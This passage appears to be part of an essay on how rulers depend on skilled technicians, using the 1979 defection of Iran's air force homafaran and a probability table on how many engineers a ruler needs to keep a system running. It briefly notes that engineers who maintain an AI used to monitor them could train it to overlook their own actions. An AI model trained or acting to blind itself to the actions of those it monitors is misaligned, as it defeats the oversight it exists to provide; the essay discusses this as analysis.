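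Iran's last shah lost the loyalty of his skilled technicians. His air force relied on technical warrant officers called *homafaran* to maintain its American aircraft, and many resented their long contracts and ranking below the officers. On 8 February 1979, about three weeks after the shah had left the country, uniformed air force men saluted the revolution's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, at his headquarters in Tehran. The next night, the Imperial Guard fought the technicians at the Doshan Tappeh air base, and the technicians armed civilians who came to help. On 11 February the military commanders declared the army neutral, and the government fell.

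The technicians mattered because their work had put them on a base in the capital with access to its weapons, and because strikes and desertions had already weakened the government. Their ability to repair aircraft had little to do with this. The new rulers purged the air force, but when Iraq invaded in September 1980, they released pilots from prison because they needed people who could fly.

The ruler also has to decide how many engineers to keep. The next table assumes that each engineer has a 2% chance of being willing to sabotage the system, that each independently has a 30% chance of leaving in a crisis, and that any three can keep it running.

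| Engineers | Chance that at least one is a potential saboteur | Chance that fewer than three stay in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 66% |
| 5 | 10% | 16% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 64% | almost zero |

About ten engineers looks like a good compromise, and a ruler could pay ten people extremely well for less than the cost of a battalion. He could also require two of them to approve every change, or have an AI read everything they do. But if the same engineers maintain the AI, they can train it to overlook what they do. The figures also hold only if any engineer can do any other's work. If each is the only one who understands some part of the system, a single departure leaves nobody to repair that part, and engineers dismissed years earlier may be unable to take over.

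The right-hand column is fragile because, like the calculation about two reviewers, it assumes that people decide independently. Engineers who work in the same building, know the same secrets and hear the same news are likely to decide together, as the Iranian technicians did. If all ten act as one, the chance that too few stay is 30% instead of 0.2%. The ruler can make a joint refusal less likely by hiring people from rival factions who distrust one another, but they then have to repair the same system together.
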